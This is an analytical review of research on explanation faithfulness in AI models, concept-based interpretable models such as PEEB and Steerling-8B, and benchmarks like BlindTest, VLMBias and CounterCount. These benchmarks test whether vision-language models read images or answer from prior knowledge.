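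Written reasoning can make a model more accurate without being a true account of how it reached its answer. Tin Nguyen and colleagues scrambled the tags in the worked examples they gave the models, so that the highlighted facts no longer matched. Accuracy fell by 2.13 points but was still 1.21 points higher than with no tags. Having a model repeat the question also helped. Some of the benefit of highlighting therefore has little to do with whether the examples link the right facts.

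Agarwal, Sree Harsha Tanneru and Himabindu Lakkaraju wrote about this problem in a 2024 paper, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*. A plausible explanation convinces the reader, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its answer. A fluent language model can easily produce a plausible explanation that isn't faithful. Giang Nguyen and colleagues cite the paper to explain why Plan-of-SQLs did better than having a model answer first and justify itself afterwards. The same concern limits what we can learn from the study of interactive interfaces. The errors in that study were in the written steps, so students could find them by reading carefully. No display could help them if the model had reached its answer in a way it never wrote down.

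Madsen and colleagues propose a stricter test of faithfulness. Someone changes part of the input or of the model's internal state, and the explanation must correctly predict how the score for the answer will change:

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Here ξ is the largest error the tester will accept. The change must also be of a kind that appeared in the model's training data. Otherwise the test has the same problem that grey patches caused for attribution maps.

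In a simpler experiment of this type, Pham and colleagues swapped descriptions at random between bird species. They compared PEEB with a 2023 classifier by Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick, which uses OpenAI's CLIP to match a photograph with each species' name and a description. With the wrong descriptions, the older classifier's accuracy fell only from 53.78% to 52.88%. It was relying on the names, so a user who took the descriptions as its reasons would have been misled, even though it had the descriptions before it answered. PEEB's accuracy fell from 64.33% to 0.88%, close to guessing.

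PEEB's descriptions determine its answers, but they may not be true. When Pham and colleagues checked GPT-4's descriptions of 20 species, they found 45% inaccurate. A network trained on a wrong description could learn to treat it as a code for the species, and the swap would ruin its accuracy in that case too. Such codes can't fully explain PEEB's accuracy, because it also recognised 41.74% of photographs of species that Pham and colleagues had kept out of its training, slightly more than an earlier method. Correcting some of the descriptions also raised accuracy by about ten points for the species concerned. But the match scores come from a neural network, and PEEB can't show why a wing scored 0.57. Similarly, users of Plan-of-SQLs can follow the plan but can't see why the language model produced it, and most of the system's errors arise in the planning.

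A medical experiment suggests that a model's writing can leave out much of the information the model holds. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model from Alibaba. Its written responses flagged 65 of the 144 dangerous cases, or 45%. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. The probe scored 0.982 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

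Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions, but the two figures measure different things. Their software also missed some of the warnings because it searched for set keywords, and an improved version raised the 45% to 73%. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The experiment still shows that a model can hold information relevant to its answer that never appears in its text.

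### Guide Labs

Giang Nguyen co-wrote the report by Madsen and colleagues, which describes the work of Guide Labs. Julius Adebayo co-founded and runs the company, and the 2021 Auburn user study cites his research on debugging. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues that attempts to reverse-engineer finished models have produced plausible-looking explanations but no reliable way to steer the models. Guide Labs instead builds the explanation into training. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters.

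Steerling-8B resembles PEEB in that it computes its output from the parts of the explanation. Guide Labs first built a system that labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text with more than 33,000 concepts. The model learns to predict these concepts, and its final stage adds up their contributions to the score for each possible word:

score of a word = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

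The remainder is whatever the concepts don't account for. Because the sum is exact, a user can see how much each concept added to a word's score, and can turn a concept up or down to change what the model writes. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) uses this to steer the model away from giving instructions for explosives.

Users can hide words in the prompt, as LIME does, to see which ones affected the output. Steerling-8B was trained to write by filling in hidden words, so a prompt with gaps resembles its training input. The model can also retrieve training texts that resemble its output, although Madsen and colleagues say this shows similarity, not influence.

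Guide Labs trained models of many sizes to find out whether the design makes them weaker. The concepts reduced performance slightly, but the loss did not grow over a thousandfold range of computing power, and the company's measures of interpretability improved. On standard tests, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These results support Giang Nguyen's claim about performance better than PEEB does, because Guide Labs compared models with and without the explanatory part at many sizes. But Guide Labs sells the approach, and a model with eight billion parameters is small by current standards.

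A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable when the concepts have no real effect on its decisions. Any concept that contributes to the sum does affect the output, which partly answers the objection, but the concept's label may still be inaccurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. They don't claim that people can understand the whole model, and the network that decides which concepts are active remains opaque.

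Basu and colleagues independently tested the steering on 132 dangerous cases written by a doctor. Before steering, Steerling-8B detected 47 and missed 85. They adjusted the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of danger, using five settings. Oddly, the best setting was to switch those concepts off, which corrected 17 of the missed cases but made the model miss 25 it had detected. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and made it miss 29, and the difference between the two approaches was not significant.

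Basu and colleagues suggest that the concepts contribute very little to the model's output, because 99.92% of the concept values were close to zero. But the model has 33,732 concepts, so about 27 were still active at a time, which might be plenty for a passage on a few subjects. A bigger problem for the test is that Steerling-8B could barely do the task in the first place. Across all 400 cases, its warnings had a correlation of 0.044 with the doctors' judgements, where 0 is chance. The result counts against using this model's concepts to repair medical advice, but a fair test of steering would need a task the model can already do reasonably well.

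## The view that high scores hide a failure to use the input

The group argues that many high scores come partly from models giving the right answer without using their input. For example, a VLM that recognises a dog in a photograph can answer that it has four legs without counting them, because dogs have four legs. That model would get full marks on a test made up of ordinary photographs.

Standard tests for VLMs allow such shortcuts. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, cite a finding that 42.9% of the questions in MMMU, a popular test of college-level subjects, don't need the picture. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-4o beat Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established tests but lost to it on the paper's own, much simpler test.

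### Earlier tests

The argument is older than VLMs. In *Strike (With) a Pose* (2019), Michael Alcorn, Nguyen and colleagues turned 3D models of familiar objects to unusual angles. Image classifiers that recognised the objects in their usual positions mislabelled them in 97% of possible poses. In *Out of Order* (2021), a similar study of text, Pham and colleagues shuffled the words of sentences at random. On many tasks, 75% to 90% of the correct answers from BERT-based classifiers stayed the same. Both results concern kinds of model that VLMs and large language models have largely replaced.

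In GlitchBench (2024), the game-glitch test from Taesiri's thesis, VLMs had to say what was unusual about a picture. OpenAI's GPT-4V, also long out of date, did best but still missed many of the glitches. Taesiri, Bezemer and others followed it with VideoGameQA-Bench (2025), which adds video and other game-testing tasks, such as writing bug reports.

### BlindTest

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues wanted to test sight separately from knowledge and reasoning. Their test, BlindTest, uses lines, circles, squares and letters in seven tasks, one of which has two versions. They gave it to four leading models of 2024.

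| Task | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Count how often two lines cross | 56.84 |
| Tell whether two circles touch or overlap | 86.70 |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 79.36 |
| Count overlapping circles | 39.44 |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 30.99 |
| Count squares nested inside each other | 74.99 |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 47.35 |
| Count the single-coloured paths between two stations | 48.90 |

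The overall average was 58.07%, compared with 24% for guessing. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 77.84%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected people to score 100%.

The first version of the paper compared the models' vision to that of a short-sighted person or, at worst, an intelligent blind person making guesses. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to this in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Vision language models are blind* (2024). Willison found the failures interesting and useful to know about, but thought they didn't justify calling the models "blind". Willison pointed out that language models can't reliably count the letters in a word either, and they are still useful.

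The paper's results support the objection. The models could read the test words and recognise a red circle when each appeared alone. They struggled when shapes overlapped or nearly touched, and some reached almost 100% once Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues moved the shapes further apart. The researchers also trained linear probes on the image encoders of two small open models. For the line and circle tasks, the probes found the right answer at least 99.47% of the time, so the encoders had captured the necessary detail. A later version of the paper has the subtitle "Failing to translate detailed visual features into words", which describes these results better than the main title. However, the researchers used probes for only two of the seven tasks and none of the four leading models.

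### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

VLMBias, the test in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, relies on familiar subjects, which BlindTest avoids. Vo and colleagues, who presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, first checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini knew the subjects. On 66 unaltered images, all five models named every subject and gave every familiar count correctly.

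Vo and colleagues then made counterfactual images, in which one feature of a familiar thing has changed. An image generator added a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe, and people removed poor or debatable pictures. Code drew the altered flags and game boards. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The full set has 1,392 images, made up of 464 different pictures at three sizes each.

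A wrong answer can match the familiar fact or be wrong in some other way. The bias rate is the share of all answers that match the familiar fact instead of the altered picture. For the five models together, the three shares were:

17.05% correct + 75.70% biased + 7.25% other errors = 100%

| Subject | Correct (%) | Bias rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Shoe and car logos | 6.13 | 92.99 |
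| National flags | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess pieces | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Optical illusions | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | 22.44 | 43.45 |

The last two subjects, illusions and grids, differ from the rest. The illusions call for a yes or no, so every wrong answer counts as biased. Half of them are the original illusions, for which the well-known answer is right. The models scored 23.74% on the altered ones. Without the original illusions, the overall accuracy across all subjects would be about 13%. The grids contain a pattern that Vo and colleagues invented, with one cell that breaks it. No model could have memorised that pattern, so a biased answer here is one that fits the surrounding cells.

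Vo and colleagues showed the animal pictures to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. They summarize human accuracy as about 45% to 96%. In their detailed results, accuracy on altered pictures was 50.00% at 0.2 seconds and 93.75% at 2 seconds. The pictures are therefore clear enough for people who have time to look, though the study tested only animals.

### Bias or poor counting?

Vo and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge overrides what is in the picture. Biased answers made up 91% of the errors (75.70 of 82.95 percentage points), but some of these could be plain miscounts, because most of the altered pictures differ from the familiar version by exactly one item. A model that overlooked one leg of a five-legged dog would answer "four", which would be scored as bias. A model that can't count the legs might also give the usual number as its best guess. People did something like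 this when they had only 0.2 seconds, giving the familiar answer 34.44% of the time.

A better argument for bias comes from an experiment in which Vo and colleagues left the pictures unchanged but wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", in a strip above each one. Accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%, although the added text made nothing harder to count. Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised accuracy by less than two points.

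Removing the background had a much larger effect. For animals, this meant cropping the picture to the legs.

| | Correct (%) | Biased (%) | Other errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 17.05 | 75.70 | 7.25 |
| Background removed | 38.14 | 35.12 | 26.74 |

The bias rate fell by about 41 points, so the surroundings do encourage the familiar answer. But only about half of the lost biased answers were replaced by correct ones and the rest by new mistakes, which suggests that many of the models couldn't count the items properly even when less of the picture pointed to the usual number.

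The results for o4-mini suggest the same. Vo and colleagues gave it labelled examples of a normal and an abnormal animal, and warned it that the next one had an unusual number of legs. Its bias rate on animals dropped from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. It mostly stopped answering with the familiar number but still usually miscounted. GPT-4.1 reached 60.81% accuracy with the same help, so the balance between bias and poor counting varies by model.

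Training a model to count seems to help more than making it larger. Moondream, an open model with only two billion parameters, counts objects by marking where each one is. It scored 74.36% on the altered animals, far above any of the five leading models, although it got none of the patterned grids right.

To find out where the information gets lost, Vo and colleagues trained linear probes to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. A probe on the image encoder was 95.26% accurate, and one on the language model's last layer was still 89.08% accurate. The complete model scored 49.71%, about the same as guessing, and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. Vo and colleagues say this confirms that the language model overrides the visual evidence.

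This evidence is weaker than it looks. They probed one small open model, not the five in the main test. The probe learned from thousands of examples and only had to choose between two classes, which is easier than counting. It may also have picked up traces of the editing that added the fifth leg. A comparison using plain rectangles drawn by code avoids the editing problem. Here the probe on the last layer scored 100%, but the complete model told four rectangles from five only 65.52% of the time. Pictures have no usual number of rectangles, so prior knowledge can't explain those mistakes. As in BlindTest, the model was bad at turning the information it held into a number, and with animals, the usual number of legs made its answers worse.

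### Measuring bias without knowing the answer

Researchers can calculate a bias rate only if they know in advance what the biased answer is. The B-score, which Vo, Taesiri, Kim and Nguyen published in 2025, avoids this by asking a language model the same question many times in two ways. In the first, every question starts a new conversation. In the second, all the questions belong to one conversation, so the model's earlier answers are part of its input. For an answer a, the score is:

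B-score(a) = P_single(a) − P_multi(a)

P_single is how often the model gives a particular answer across separate conversations, and P_multi is how often it gives that answer within a single conversation. Suppose a user asks for a random digit and the model picks 7 in 70% of separate conversations, but in only 10% of the turns of a single conversation. The B-score for 7 is then 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, a sign of bias. If the model gives an answer equally often in both settings, the score is zero.

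The B-score would probably miss much of the bias in VLMBias. When Vo and colleagues prompted the five models to double-check their counts, with the first answer still in the conversation, accuracy rose by only 2.70 points. A model that outputs "four legs" in every new conversation and repeats it throughout a long one has a B-score of zero. The B-score is better suited to answers that a model stops giving once its earlier replies are in the input.

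### How newer models score

The averages of 58.07% and 17.05% are for models from 2024 and 2025, and on BlindTest they are badly out of date. Vo and colleagues already cite OpenAI's figure of 90% for o3 and o4-mini with tools to crop and enlarge the image. By early 2026 some models scored higher. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, compared its Seed models with three American rivals on both tests in *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026).

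| Model | BlindTest (%) | VLMBias (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.2 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 84.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | 97.5 | 50.6 |
| Seed1.8 | 93.0 | 62.0 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 98.6 | 77.4 |

Alibaba's Qwen team reports that three of its Qwen3.5 models score 96.7% to 97.0% on BlindTest, compared with 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.8% for GPT-5-mini. So only the best models are close to solving the test. When the team released Qwen3.8 in August 2026, it reported results on a harder visual test, BabyVision, instead of BlindTest.

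VLMBias has stayed difficult for longer than BlindTest. GPT-5.2 scored 84.2% on BlindTest but only 28.0% on VLMBias, slightly below the 30.72% that Vo and colleagues measured for the earlier GPT-5. A model can evidently learn to handle overlapping shapes without learning to notice a fifth leg. But Seed2.0 Pro scored 77.4% on VLMBias, so this failure isn't permanent either.

These scores come from companies that sell models and may have run the tests differently. In ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch*, a star marks some of the rivals' figures, including Gemini's VLMBias score, as taken from public technical reports. Both tests are public, so a developer could train on similar pictures, which would raise the score without necessarily making the model better at reading other unusual images. The models in the table date from early 2026 or before, so their scores don't show how well the best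 models performed at the end of the year.

### Studies that build on the tests

ByteDance and Qwen use the group's tests to measure visual perception, which shows the group's influence but adds nothing to the argument about causes. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) contribute to that argument in *CounterCount*. They object that earlier tests of counting bias, including VLMBias, are small, often involve large numbers that are hard to count anyway, or contain ambiguous pictures. Their test has 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, mostly with small counts, such as a rabbit with four ears.

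Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The questions were multiple choice with four options, so guessing would give 25% and the scores aren't comparable with those on VLMBias. Of the models' errors on altered images, 77% matched the usual count, compared with at most about a third if the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Bias therefore still accounts for a large share of the errors even when the counts are small.

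The comparison also includes newer models than ByteDance's does, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. Google's Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, scored 64.6% on the altered images. This is good evidence for the group's view, because judging by ordinary images alone would have meant picking the wrong model. However, Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main test. Switching it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered images by an average of 3.8 points, and the researchers did not report the same experiment for Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna.

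Alzahrani and colleagues tried several other ways to weaken the bias. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images had been altered. They also found that when models gave biased answers, their attention (the weight the network gives each region) was lower on the relevant parts of the picture. Artificially increasing that weight reduced the bias. This intervention goes further than a probe because it changes how the model uses the information.

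Poor counting still contributed to the errors. Accuracy on altered images was 69% when the right answer was two and 20% when it was seven or more. Models also gave the usual count more often when something had been removed from the image (64% to 67%) than when something had been added (22% to 36%). VLMBias can't show this difference for animals because all of its altered animals have an extra leg.

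The two studies disagree about whether larger models are more biased. Vo and colleagues compared a small and a large model from each of two open families, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, and found that the larger ones were more biased. They suggest that a model that has memorised more facts has more to be misled by. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models were less biased in every open family they tested except Gemma 3. Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule, and the newer results make it unlikely that larger models are generally more biased.

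A model that answers from memory will nearly always be right about how many legs a real dog has, but it is unreliable for work whose purpose is to find exceptions, such as game testing or reading medical scans. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) used altered images from several fields, including medicine and industry. On the altered medical images, GPT-5 was right 31.5% of the time and gave the expected but wrong answer 66.3% of the time. It scored only 60.8% on the unaltered medical images, so part of the problem was that it read medical images poorly. On altered industrial images it scored 85.1%, which suggests that how strongly a model favors the expected answer depends heavily on the subject.
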